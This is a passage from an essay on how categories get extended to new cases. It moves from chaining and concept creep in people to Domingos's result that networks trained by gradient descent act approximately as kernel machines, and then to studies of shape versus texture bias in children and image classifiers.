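Judging each case against other recent ones is a simple way to produce this effect. Suppose the colours run from 0 (purple) to 100 (blue), spread evenly within each half of the scale, and someone calls a dot blue if it is bluer than most of the recent dots. At first, half the dots come from above 50, so the boundary is at 50. When only 6% come from above 50, half of all dots fall below 27, so the boundary moves to 27. People's answers moved in this direction, but that doesn't show they used this rule.

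In chaining, new members extend the category from its edge, and people classify the old cases as before, as everyone in the A community does. In the dot experiment, by contrast, people changed their answer for the same shade, and they would do so even if no new shade appeared. Chaining also needs intermediate cases, while a boundary can shift in either direction whenever the mix of cases changes. To find out which has happened to a real category, it helps to show people an old borderline case and see whether they still classify it the same way.

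The psychologist Nick Haslam (2016) used the term *concept creep* for the broadening of psychology's concepts of harm, including abuse, bullying, trauma and prejudice. These concepts have spread to new kinds of case, as when "bullying" came to cover workplaces and the internet as well as playgrounds, and also to milder cases of the old kind. The spread to new kinds looks like chaining, and the spread to milder cases looks more like the dots. But words can also change because people learn something, for example that repeated humiliation does lasting damage, which neither mechanism describes.

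### Following the chain or going back to the start

It is hard to see what could make a drifted classifier category wrong, because the correct classifier for a blog is the one competent speakers use. Someone who counted everything with *méi* today, as people did under the Tang, would be making a mistake, even though they would be following an older pattern.

Speakers don't seem to consult the original cases. Grewal and Xu (2020), in *Chaining and historical adjective extension*, predicted which English adjectives would be used with which nouns over 150 years, and found that an exemplar model did best. They also found that a prototype fixed at its 1840s position predicted considerably worse as time went on than one that moved as an adjective gained nouns. This comparison may overstate the point, because they recalculated the nouns' positions every decade, so a fixed prototype would go out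 of date even if an adjective kept the same nouns. Some of the changes also had little to do with resemblance, such as "alcohol" acquiring the adjective "illegal" in the 1920s because of Prohibition.

If we accept the chain, though, we must also accept that there was often no correct answer beforehand. If a community compares new cases with all the current members of each category, the training cases at 0 and 10 don't determine whether 4.5 belongs to A or B. One answer becomes correct once people have settled on it, much as Goodman's entrenched words owe their status to past use.

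That is harmless for counting blogs, but not when a category is supposed to pick out things with a particular property. Suppose people start with rattlesnakes, call similar-looking snakes "venomous", then extend the word to snakes that look like those, until it covers a snake with no venom. That snake wouldn't be venomous even if everyone agreed to call it that. Comparing each new snake with the original rattlesnakes would stop small errors from adding up, but it could also exclude a venomous snake that looks nothing like a rattlesnake. The original cases are useful as evidence of what to look for.

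Courts sometimes have to choose openly which similarities count. In 1852 New York's highest court held a drug maker liable to a customer it had never dealt with, because it had sold poison labelled as a harmless medicine. Later judges extended the exception for dangerous products to a scaffold and a coffee urn, and in 1916 to a car with a defective wheel, which has very little in common with a jar of poison. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, who decided the car case, ruled that the exception covers anything reasonably certain to endanger life if made carelessly, rather than relying on the car's resemblance to an urn. This replaced the chain of resemblances with a criterion that both the poison and the car meet, and it gave later judges a way to reject a product that merely resembled the last one.

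Going back to the original cases removes the effect of order, but it doesn't determine which similarities count or how much, and those cases may be a bad sample. The earliest bottle on Xu and colleagues' list is made of glass, and someone who treated glass as essential would exclude most of the bottles in a modern kitchen.

Suppose a school starts expelling pupils for bullying because older children have repeatedly beaten up younger ones. If teachers compare each incident only with the last one they punished, they could eventually expel someone for a single rude message without noticing how much the rule had changed. Comparing the message with the original beatings would make the change obvious. But a group of pupils shutting someone out of every conversation for a year also looks very unlike the beatings, so teachers who compared only outward behaviour with the original cases would punish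 neither incident. To treat the two differently, they would have to know what was wrong with the beatings.

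## A digit classifier: the similarity measure that gradient descent builds

Teachers who compare a new incident with old ones have to decide what mattered about the old ones, but someone who trains a neural network to read handwritten digits doesn't. Each image in the standard collection, MNIST, is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels with a label from 0 to 9. The programmer supplies the images and labels but doesn't specify whether loops, strokes or slant matter. The trained network still assigns a label to a digit in unfamiliar handwriting, so something must have determined which resemblances count.

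The computer scientist Pedro Domingos argued in 2020 that such a network in effect compares the new image with all its training images, using a measure of similarity that training produces. The mathematics is short, and a model with only two features is enough to show most of the important parts.

### Training on two cases

A neural network is a formula that turns a list of numbers into an output. It has many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. (Engineers call most of these "weights", but they are different from the weight of a respect.) *Gradient descent* adjusts the parameters in small steps. At each step, a program measures the *loss*, a number for how far the outputs are from the correct answers. For each parameter, it calculates the rate of change of the loss as that parameter alone increases. The list of these rates is the *gradient*. The program then moves every parameter a little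 in the direction that reduces the loss. The *learning rate* sets the size of the steps.

The simplest model has one parameter for each feature:

f(x) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂

Suppose the training cases are (1, 3), with the correct answer +1, and (−1, −3), with the correct answer −1. Both parameters start at 0, the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, and the learning rate is 0.01. Each step multiplies every training case's feature values by its error (the correct answer minus the output) and by the learning rate, then adds the results to the parameters. The errors start at 1 and −1, so the first step takes the parameters to (0.02, 0.06). The output for (1, 3) is then 0.2, which leaves an error of 0.8. The next step takes the parameters to (0.036, 0.108), and the errors shrink by a fifth with each step. The parameters approach (0.1, 0.3), where both outputs are correct.

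The conflict case (1, −3) matches one training case in the first feature and the other in the second. Its output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the model gives it the same label as (−1, −3).

Now divide the second feature by 9 in every case and train again from zero.

| | Original units | Second feature divided by 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Training case for +1 | (1, 3) | (1, 1/3) |
| Training case for −1 | (−1, −3) | (−1, −1/3) |
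| Parameters after training | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.9, 0.3) |
| Errors on the training cases | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Output for the conflict case | −0.8 | +0.8 |

Dividing the second feature by 9 has reversed the classification of the conflict case. If that feature were an area, this would be no more than a switch from square feet to square yards. Both models fit the training cases perfectly, so more training wouldn't change either of them. A learner could fit the training cases by using either feature, but gradient descent relies more on the one with the larger numbers, because each parameter grows in proportion to its feature. If we divided by 3 instead of 9, the two features would be equally large and the output for the conflict case would be 0.

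The result also depends on the starting parameters. Suppose they start at (0.9, −0.3) in the original units. The outputs for both training cases are 0 as before, so gradient descent makes the same corrections and the parameters end at (1, 0). The model then fits the training cases perfectly, gives the second feature no weight, and outputs +1 for the conflict case.

### Kernel machines

A *kernel* is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are treated as being. A *kernel machine* makes its prediction from a weighted sum of the kernel values between the new input x and the training cases c₁, c₂ and so on:

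f(x) = a₁K(x, c₁) + a₂K(x, c₂) + … + b

The exemplar account has this form. If K is exp(−d), every member of category A has a coefficient of 1, every member of B has −1 and b is 0, then the output is the difference between the two summed similarities. A kernel machine normally learns its coefficients, so some training cases can count for more than others. *xRFM* (2025) gives two common kernels: the Laplace, which is essentially the exponential from the exemplar account, and the Gaussian, which uses the squared distance. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, point out that people usually choose the kernel by hand, to suit the data, before they fit the coefficients. The programmer of such a machine therefore has to answer Goodman's question about which respects count.

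Our two-feature model, started from zero, is also a kernel machine. Its kernel is the dot product:

K(x, c) = x₁c₁ + x₂c₂

The subscripts in this formula number the features. The conflict case (1, −3) has a kernel value of 1 − 9, or −8, with (1, 3), and of 8 with (−1, −3). If we add up each training case's errors over all the steps and multiply by the learning rate, we get coefficients of 0.05 and −0.05. The output is therefore 0.05 × (−8) − 0.05 × 8, which is −0.8 again. Dividing the second feature by 9 divides its term in the kernel by 81, so changing a feature's units changes the weight of that respect in the similarity measure.

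The dot product is an odd measure of similarity, because it can rate an input as more similar to a training case than the training case is to itself. The kernel value of (1, 3) with itself is 10, but its kernel value with (10, 30) is 100. Kernel values can also be negative, in which case a training case labelled +1 counts against the label +1.

### Domingos's theorem

In a network with several layers, the output is no longer a simple sum over features. But over a very short stretch of training, we can still calculate how each training case changes the output for a new input. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) derives this using only the chain rule from calculus.

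Let eᵢ be the *error signal* of training case cᵢ, which is how fast the loss would fall if the output for that case rose. With the loss in our example, it is just the correct answer minus the output. If the steps are infinitely small, gradient descent changes each parameter pⱼ at the rate

dpⱼ/dt = e₁ ∂f(c₁)/∂pⱼ + e₂ ∂f(c₂)/∂pⱼ + …

The derivative ∂f(c₁)/∂pⱼ is how much the output for c₁ would change if pⱼ were slightly larger. Changing the parameters also changes the output for a new input x. By the chain rule, we find the total change by multiplying each parameter's rate of change by its effect on f(x) and adding up the results:

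df(x)/dt = ∂f(x)/∂p₁ × dp₁/dt + ∂f(x)/∂p₂ × dp₂/dt + …

Substituting the first formula into the second and collecting the terms for each training case gives

df(x)/dt = e₁K(x, c₁) + e₂K(x, c₂) + …

where

K(x, c) = ∂f(x)/∂p₁ × ∂f(c)/∂p₁ + ∂f(x)/∂p₂ × ∂f(c)/∂p₂ + …

This K is the *gradient kernel*. It is large when the parameter changes that raise the output for one input also raise it for the other, negative when they lower it, and zero when the two outputs depend on different parameters. When a training step corrects the network's answer to one handwritten 7, the gradient kernel measures how much that step changes its answer to another image.

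Adding up these changes gives the main result. The final output for a new input is its starting output plus a contribution from each training case, equal to the error signal times the gradient kernel, accumulated over the whole of training.

Two inputs can be far apart and still have similar gradients, as in Domingos's example of the peaks of a sine wave. Nearby inputs can also have very different gradients. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) trained a network on a square wave, which jumps between −1 and +1. The trained network's gradients were very different for nearby points on opposite sides of a jump.

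Domingos then rearranged the result into the form of a kernel machine. He defined the *path kernel* of two inputs as their gradient kernel added up over training, and made each training case's coefficient an average of its error signals. He concluded that deep networks are approximately kernel machines, a method that he says "simply memorizes the data" and compares new inputs with it. He also thought this cast doubt on the common view that deep learning works by discovering new ways to represent data.

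### Objections to the rearrangement

The coefficients in Domingos's formula can vary with the new input, as he acknowledges in a remark after the proof, whereas those in an ordinary kernel machine are the same for every input. Suppose a training case has an error signal of 1 in the first half of training and 0.2 in the second half. Its gradient kernel with one new input is 2 in the first half and 0 in the second, and its gradient kernel with another is 0 in the first half and 2 in the second. If training lasts one unit of time, both inputs have a path kernel of 1 with the training case. But the training case adds 1 to the output for the first input and only 0.2 to the output for the second, so its coefficients must be 1 and 0.2.

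This matters because if coefficients could vary freely with the input, we could write any function as a "kernel machine", much as Hahn and Chater could turn any rule into a measure of similarity. Training determines Domingos's coefficients, but they are still responsible for some of what the word "similarity" suggests the kernel does. Courtois and colleagues prefer to stop before the rearrangement. They point out that the *change* in the network at each moment is exactly a kernel machine, and that the trained network is the sum of these changes.

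Domingos's proof also assumes infinitely small steps. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) removed this assumption in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*. The gradient for a new input changes during a step, so they average it along the straight line between the old parameters and the new ones. For each training case, they use the gradient at the start of the step, since that is the one the program used. The trained network exactly equals a sum of kernel machines, one for each step, provided that before training, it gives the same output for every input.

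The sum reduces to a single kernel machine if the error signals stay constant throughout training. Bell and colleagues get constant error signals for classifiers by treating the logarithm of each category's probability as the output. A training case still loses influence once the network classifies it confidently, because the gradient of its log-probability shrinks, and its kernel values shrink with it. When they plotted the kernel values, some training cases near the boundary between categories counted for more than others, which they attribute to the network still misclassifying those cases late in training.

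They checked the formula on a small network trained to separate three clusters of points, and it matched the network's outputs to within rounding error. For a network trained on MNIST, the match depended on how many gradient evaluations they averaged within each step. With one, which corresponds to the earlier approximation, the predictions were noticeably off, but with 200 they closely matched the network's outputs.

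Bell and colleagues also found that, in most directions in the clusters experiment, the kernel values were higher and the predictions more confident farther from the training cases. Similarity measured this way can rise with distance, as it does for (10, 30) in our two-feature model, whereas in an exemplar model it only falls.

### Kernels that stay fixed

In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the gradient kernel under that name two years before Domingos's paper. They proved that as the layers of a network become infinitely wide, the kernel stops changing during training. It then depends only on the number of layers, the function each unit applies to its input and how widely the random starting parameters vary, so we could write it down before seeing any labels.

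For such a network, the training labels don't affect which respects count. The formula also builds the kernel from dot products of the inputs, so the units of measurement and the zero point still matter. For example, if we add 10 to the first feature of (1, 3) and (1, −3), their dot product goes from −8 to 112. The zero point can even affect the shape of the predictions. Earlier work had shown that very wide networks with ReLU units, which output zero until their input passes a threshold and then rise in a straight line, extend their predictions in straight lines far from the origin. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the predictions follow a quadratic curve instead if the training cases are very far from the origin and the new input is close to it. The distance between the training cases and the new input can be the same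 in both situations.

Real networks have finite width, and their kernels do change. The result also requires scaling the parameters in a way that, according to the survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), people don't typically use. Guo and colleagues cite experiments in which the best networks clearly outperformed versions with fixed kernels, which suggests the changes are useful.

### Kernels that change

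A small extension of the two-feature model shows how a kernel can change. Give each feature two parameters that multiply each other:

f(x) = p₁q₁x₁ + p₂q₂x₂

Its gradient kernel is

K(x, c) = (p₁² + q₁²)x₁c₁ + (p₂² + q₂²)x₂c₂

The two terms in brackets are the weights of the two features, and they now depend on the parameters. If all four parameters start at 0.1, both features have a weight of 0.02. The table shows what happens if we train this model on the same two cases as before, with very small steps.

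| | Weights before training | Weights after training | Output for the conflict case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 0.02 and 0.02 | 0.06 and 0.65 | −0.94 |
| Second feature divided by 9 | 0.02 and 0.02 | 1.97 and 0.09 | +0.97 |

Each parameter now grows in proportion to its partner as well as to its feature, so the weight of whichever feature gets ahead grows even faster. In the original units, the second feature ends with about ten times the weight of the first. Unlike a fixed kernel, this model has learned which feature to judge similarity by. But a kernel that changes in training is not necessarily better, because this model had only the size of the numbers to learn from, and it exaggerated an advantage that came from the choice of units.

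### Recursive feature machines

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a general account in which networks give features weight in proportion to how strongly those features influence the predictions.

We can measure this influence by calculating how much a trained model's output for each training case would change if we slightly changed each input feature, such as the brightness of a pixel. These sensitivities are gradients with respect to the input, whereas the gradient kernel uses gradients with respect to the parameters. For every pair of features, we multiply the two sensitivities and average the result over the training cases. The resulting table is the *average gradient outer product*, which we can call M. Its diagonal shows how much each feature matters, and the other entries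 show which features work together.

A *recursive feature machine* uses M to let a kernel machine learn features, an ability that *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes as natively absent from kernel machines. It starts with a kernel that weights all features equally, fits the coefficients and computes M. It then refits the coefficients with a kernel that measures distance using M, computes a new M, and repeats. The diagonal of M plays much the same part as the attention weights in Nosofsky's model, except that an algorithm calculates the weights from the training cases instead of a psychologist estimating them from people's answers.

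Suppose the model at one stage is f(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.3x₂. The sensitivities are 0.1 and 0.3 for every training case, so the diagonal of M is 0.01 and 0.09, and the other two entries are 0.03. If two inputs differ by u in the first feature and v in the second, their squared distance is

0.01u² + 0.06uv + 0.09v² = (0.1u + 0.3v)²

The inputs (3, 0) and (0, 1) are then at distance 0, because the model gives 0.3 for both. This measure looks much like the one Hahn and Chater contrived from a rule. However, the machine uses its measure to classify new cases, so the measure can turn out to be bad.

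Radhakrishnan and colleagues found evidence that networks do something similar. Each layer's parameters stretch some combinations of its inputs and shrink others. Across 121 classification tasks, this pattern had a median correlation of more than 0.85 with the average gradient outer product. They proved that the two match for some special ways of training, but for ordinary networks the match is an observed regularity.

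The learned weights aren't always the ones a person would choose. One network learned to tell whether people in photographs were wearing lipstick, with about 91% accuracy on new photographs. Its largest weights were on the pixels around the eyes. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced everyone's lips with those of one person, accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points, but replacing the eyes in the same way lowered it by 27. This test is better evidence than a map of the weights alone, because it shows that the network's answers depended on the eyes.

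The weights can also keep changing after the network has learned its training cases. In another experiment, a network learned to tell 500 images of aeroplanes from 53 of trucks. Each image had a small star in one corner, black for one category and white for the other. The network soon classified nearly all the training images correctly but only about 80% of new ones. With further training, the star's pixels gained weight, and accuracy on new images rose to 99%. The earlier and later versions of the network would therefore have disagreed about many new images, although both were almost perfect on the training cases.

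### Optimisers used in practice

People rarely train networks with plain gradient descent. *Stochastic* gradient descent calculates each step from a random batch of training cases, and *momentum* adds part of each step to the next. RMSprop and Adam also rescale the steps, so that parameters with consistently large gradients don't move much farther than others. Guo and colleagues extended Domingos's formula to all of these methods. Because the batches are random, the final network depends partly on chance, so their formula gives the average output over many possible runs. Its error shrinks with the learning rate, though more slowly for Adam.

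The proofs assume that the network's output varies smoothly with its parameters. ReLU units violate this assumption at their thresholds, and Guo and colleagues leave a rigorous treatment of them to future work. Their image experiments used ReLU units, so those experiments illustrate the theory, but the proofs don't strictly cover them.

In the extended formula, the choice of optimiser changes the kernel. In the original two-feature model, plain gradient descent moved the second parameter three times as far as the first. Adam moves them equally (apart from the effect of a tiny constant in its formula) because it divides each step by the typical size of that parameter's gradients. Starting from zero, it ends at (0.25, 0.25), which also fits both training cases perfectly. But the two methods give opposite verdicts on the conflict case (2, −1), even with the same training cases, units and starting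 parameters. Plain gradient descent gives it 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and Adam gives it 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25.

### Unfamiliar shapes and digits

Domingos thought his theorem helped explain why networks often do badly on inputs far from any training case. Courtois and colleagues looked for this with a task that has a simple exact solution. The network is given the outline of a shape and has to fill it in. The solution is to go along each row of pixels and count how many times the row has crossed the outline. A pixel is inside the shape if the count is odd.

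Courtois and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 shapes. On new shapes of the same kind, the area it filled overlapped 99.8% with the correct area. On a much more convoluted shape the overlap was only 51%, so the network hadn't learned the counting rule. The researchers took this as support for Domingos's view that networks interpolate between known examples.

Some of their other results point the other way. They designed a small network for single rows that could follow the counting rule exactly. When they made it wide enough, it learned the rule from rows with 10 marks and made almost no errors on 100,000 rows with 20. But after they slightly enlarged one of the network's components, it no longer learned the task.

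In an even simpler task, each row had 64 positions and two marks, and the network had to determine whether the middle of the row lay between the marks. Comparing rows position by position doesn't help, because a row with marks at 20 and 40 differs as much from one with marks at 20 and 50, where the answer is yes, as from one with marks at 20 and 25, where it is no. After training on 1,024 examples with plain gradient descent, the network classified all 2,016 possible rows correctly. Domingos's theorem applies to this network too, so the theorem can't be the reason other networks fail.

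Guo and colleagues ran similar tests on 100 MNIST images, ten of each digit, comparing their gradients before and after training. At first, the similarities between images of the same digit overlapped with those between images of different digits. By the end, images of the same digit had very similar gradients, and images of different digits had gradients with hardly any similarity. A good measure of similarity should group the digits this way, but this one did so only as the network learned to classify them.

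They then trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 only. The gradients for these five digits formed separate clusters, while those for 5 to 9 stayed jumbled. Guo and colleagues describe this as a failure to extrapolate, which seems a little harsh. Nothing in the training cases required the network to separate a 7 from a 9, and a person who had seen only the first five digits might not know that 7 and 9 are different symbols.

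Printed digits are a fairer test, because each one belongs to a class that a network trained on all ten handwritten digits has learned. The network did fairly well on printed 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, and poorly on 6, 7 and 9. It tended to be more accurate on digits whose printed and handwritten versions had similar gradients. There were only ten printed images of each digit, so the ranking of the digits may not be reliable. The letters M, N, U, V and A, which the network had also never seen, had low similarity to all the digits.

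Guo and colleagues trace such failures to parts of the network that training never adjusts. In one example, the training inputs run from 0 to 1.98, and one of the network's six ReLU units responds only to inputs above 2. It outputs zero for every training case, so gradient descent never changes its weights. An input of 2.5 activates the unit, which then adds an arbitrary amount to the output. Similarly, the conflict case (1, −3) is the sum of −0.8 × (1, 3) and (1.8, −0.6), and the second part is at right angles to both training cases. Gradient descent sets the output for the first part but leaves the output for the second at its initial value.

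### Memorising and comparing

Domingos's formula is correct, and later work has removed several of its original restrictions. But the formula implies much less about new cases than the claim that "networks only memorise and compare" suggests.

A kernel machine can be right very far from its training cases. Suppose a model with one parameter, f(x) = px, starts with p = 0 and learns that the answer for 1 is 2. It will then give 2,000 for an input of 1,000, which is right if the true answer is always twice the input, even though the only training case is 999 away. If the true answer is instead twice the square of the input, the model is wrong by a factor of 1,000. The model is the same kernel machine in both cases, and its success depends on whether its kernel suits the problem.

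The trained network doesn't keep its training cases either, at least not in a form it could look up. The two-feature model ends with the parameters 0.1 and 0.3. It would have ended with the same parameters if (1, 3) had been its only training case, so we can't tell from them which cases it was trained on. To compute their kernel, Bell and colleagues had to save the network's parameters at every step and go back to the training images. They also note that other paths between the same initial and final parameters would give different kernels with the same outputs, so there may be no single fact about how similar two images are for a given network.

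A network classifies a digit by running the image through its layers. The comparison with training cases appears only in our analysis of how training produced the parameters, so the formula doesn't show that the network meets Hahn and Chater's criterion for using resemblance. The formula would also hold for a network that had learned an exact rule, such as counting crossings. We therefore can't use it to determine whether GPT-J, for example, forms nouns from invented adjectives by analogy or in some other way.

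The formula also doesn't usually predict a classification in advance. To find the kernel values for a new image, we need the network's gradients for that image throughout training, and by then we could just run the trained network on the image. Very wide networks are an exception, because their kernel is known beforehand. For other networks, the measure of similarity depends on the architecture, the starting parameters, the units, the optimiser and the training cases together.

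Once all of these are fixed (including the random choices of batches), each new case gets exactly one verdict. In that sense the network's extension of a concept is fully determinate, more so than most people's. But a programmer who measured in square yards would get the opposite verdict on (1, −3) from one who measured in square feet, and neither would see an error in training. With digits, we can often find out which verdict is right by asking the person who wrote them, but in the example with two training cases there is no one to ask.

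## A cat with elephant skin: shape against texture in image networks

A child who hears a new word for one unfamiliar object has even fewer examples than a network with two training cases. In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones tested which similarities children use to extend such a word. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes a session in which an experimenter showed a three-year-old a blue, wooden, U-shaped object about two inches across and called it a "dax". The experimenter then brought out seven more objects. Some differed from the dax in size, some in texture (they were cloth or sponge), and some in shape. The child had to say whether each one was a dax, or which of two was.

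Two- and three-year-olds and adults all extended the word to objects with the same shape, even if the size or texture was different. Psychologists call this the *shape bias*. In a later experiment, described in *Competition Between Object Topology and Surface Features*, children chose among an object with a matching shape, one with a matching grey patch and one with neither. They chose the shape match 68 times out of 84, compared with about 28 expected from guessing.

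The dax itself doesn't determine this answer. *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)* (van der Zee, Zulch and Mills, 2012) describes teaching the word to Gable, a border collie who already knew the names of 43 toys. After ten minutes of training, Gable was given ten choices between an object the size of the dax and a larger one, and he fetched the dax-sized one every time, whatever its shape or texture. After living with the dax for 39 days, he tended to go by texture instead. Gable is only one dog, but he had much the same training case as the children and extended the word differently. Scientific American suggests that size and texture may have stood out to him because he picked things up in his mouth.

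### Words that direct attention

Children use shape differently in different comparisons. In *Naming in young children*, Smith, Jones and Landau (1996) showed 24 three-year-olds and 24 students objects with gadgets attached, such as a cork board with coloured gears. Half of each group learned a name for an object, such as "amlas", and said whether other objects had the same name. The rest said whether the objects were alike. In both age groups, those asked about likeness generally accepted only identical objects, while those asked about the name also accepted objects with the same gadgets on a different base.

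In further experiments, Smith and colleagues showed the children and adults what the objects were for. This changed the adults' answers about both likeness and naming, but it changed the children's answers only about likeness. The children seemed to choose which similarity mattered for naming automatically, without using what they understood about the objects' function, although they could use it to judge likeness. So even for the same child and the same objects, a general judgement of similarity is a poor guide to how the child will extend a word.

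Children seem to learn this habit from words they already know. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues report in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation* that the number of words a child can say predicts the shape bias better than the child's age does. They also report that children taught to attend to shape later learned nouns faster outside the laboratory. Many early English nouns, such as "cup" and "chair", name things with similar shapes, so a child who has learned them has some evidence that shape will matter for the next noun.

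The habit also depends on the object and the language. English-speaking children may extend "some dax" by material if the dax is a soft or runny substance. By age three, they tend to require a match in texture as well as shape if the object has eyes. In another study, the objects had four short pipe cleaners that could pass for legs. Japanese-speaking children, who heard a verb form used for animals, extended the name only to objects that matched in both shape and texture, while English-speaking children extended it by shape alone. Kucker and colleagues describe shape as a child's first best guess about a category, which further experience can correct.

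### Conflict images

Image networks face a similar problem. ImageNet, a standard training collection, has labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. In nearly all of them, an animal with a cat's shape also has a cat's fur, so a network could learn to recognise cats by either. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) separated shape from texture in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which detect the same small patterns all over an image and combine them in successive layers.

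Geirhos and colleagues made each conflict image from a photograph of an object and a picture of a texture, such as a cat and a patch of elephant skin. A program then altered the image until it had the layout of the cat and the fine patterns of the elephant skin. This technique, *style transfer*, can also make a photograph look like a painting. They produced 1,280 such images from 16 categories, using only source pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly.

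People saw each image for a fifth of a second, then saw visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. They were told there was no right or wrong answer. The table shows how often people and networks chose the shape's category, as a share of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| Who or what classified the images | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
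| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

For one cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers. The table leaves out the many answers that matched neither category, which occurred because both people and networks had trouble recognising a substantial share of the images.

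Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and kept its label. The repainted cats had all sorts of textures, so texture no longer helped to identify them. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs chose the shape 81% of the time on the conflict images, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on the originals. The original preference for texture must therefore have depended on the training images.

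Another of their experiments shows why training on ordinary photographs had not produced this result. They tested a network that could examine only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show the outline of an animal. Its top five answers included the right category for 70% of images when it was trained and tested on ordinary photographs, but for only 10% when it was trained and tested on repainted ones. Ordinary training therefore did little to make a network learn overall shape.

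### Removing one feature at a time

For several years, many researchers took these results to show that CNNs recognise things mainly by texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three faults in the experiment:

- The textures also contained colours and bits of shape. One image combined the shape of a boat with a "chair" texture in which parts of chairs were still visible.
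- Style transfer put the texture in the background as well as on the object, so the texture covered a much larger area than the shape did.
- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

Burgert and colleagues also thought that a forced choice between shape and texture was the wrong test. They took 800 ordinary photographs, reduced one feature at a time, and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, this time choosing from written category names.

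| Who or what classified the images | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

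Each number is the share of accuracy kept. The basic ResNet-50 kept four fifths of its accuracy without texture, but just over a quarter without local shape. With longer training and more varied alterations to the training images, the same architecture kept more than twice as much accuracy without local shape. ViT, a *vision transformer*, compares patches from all over an image, and its results were close to those of the modern ResNet-50. CLIP, a transformer trained to match pictures with captions, came closest to people. But without local shape, EfficientNet did even worse than the basic ResNet-50, although it also had an elaborate training procedure.

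Numbers are safer to compare within a column than across a row. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a nearly identical texture filter left about 52% of the texture score, while the finer shuffle left about 18% of the shape score. A network that depended equally on shape and texture could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle. Shuffling also creates artificial edges. When the researchers drew the lines of an 8 by 8 grid over unshuffled photographs, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54%, compared with 7% when they shuffled the pieces. The lines account for only part of the damage.

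The most useful feature also varied with the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on five collections each of ordinary photographs, medical images, and aerial or satellite images. Networks trained on ordinary photographs relied most on local shape. Those trained on medical images tended to rely on colour, which helps distinguish stained cells or skin conditions, although this varied a good deal between collections. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture than the others, probably because fields and housing estates have characteristic patterns but no standard outline.

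What a network had already learned about other categories also affected which similarities it used for new ones, as with children who already know many nouns. Networks trained on ImageNet before they saw the aerial images lost up to 20% less accuracy when texture or colour was reduced.

### Preference and reliance

A *preference* for texture means that texture decides the answer when it conflicts with shape. *Reliance* on texture means that accuracy falls when texture is missing. A network can prefer one feature and rely on the other, even with fixed weights. Suppose a network calculates

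output = shape + 2 × texture

and answers "cat" if the output is positive and "elephant" if it is negative. Each feature is 1 if it looks like a cat's, −1 if it looks like an elephant's and 0 if the network can't make it out.

| Picture | Shape | Texture | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with visible fur | 1 | 1 | 3 | cat |
| Cat with blurred fur | 1 | 0 | 1 | cat |
| Cat's fur, shape scrambled | 0 | 1 | 2 | cat |
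| Blurred fur, shape scrambled | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Cat with elephant skin | 1 | −1 | −1 | elephant |

Now suppose only three out of ten cat photographs show the fur clearly. If we blur all ten, the network still classifies them all correctly. If we scramble their shapes instead, it correctly classifies only the three with visible fur. The network therefore relies on shape for these photographs, although it classifies by texture when the two conflict. Its reliance on a feature depends on how often that feature is available as well as on the network's weights.

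Preference, too, depends on the strength of the texture in the image as well as on the weights. If the elephant skin is so faint that it counts as −0.4 instead of −1, the output for the last picture is 0.2 and the answer changes to "cat". Style transfer gave Geirhos and colleagues little control over the strength of the texture in their conflict images.

### New measurements in 2026

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, raised several objections to the conflict images. In one image, the texture of an elephant hides the shape of a keyboard, so a network that answers "elephant" may have had no usable shape to choose instead. The usual score also doesn't show how often a network recognises either feature. A network that gets the shape right 8% of the time and the texture 2% scores the same as one that gets them right 80% and 20% of the time. Researchers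 had also ignored answers outside the chosen categories. When Kim and colleagues allowed all 1,000 ImageNet categories, CNNs identified the shape in only 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%.

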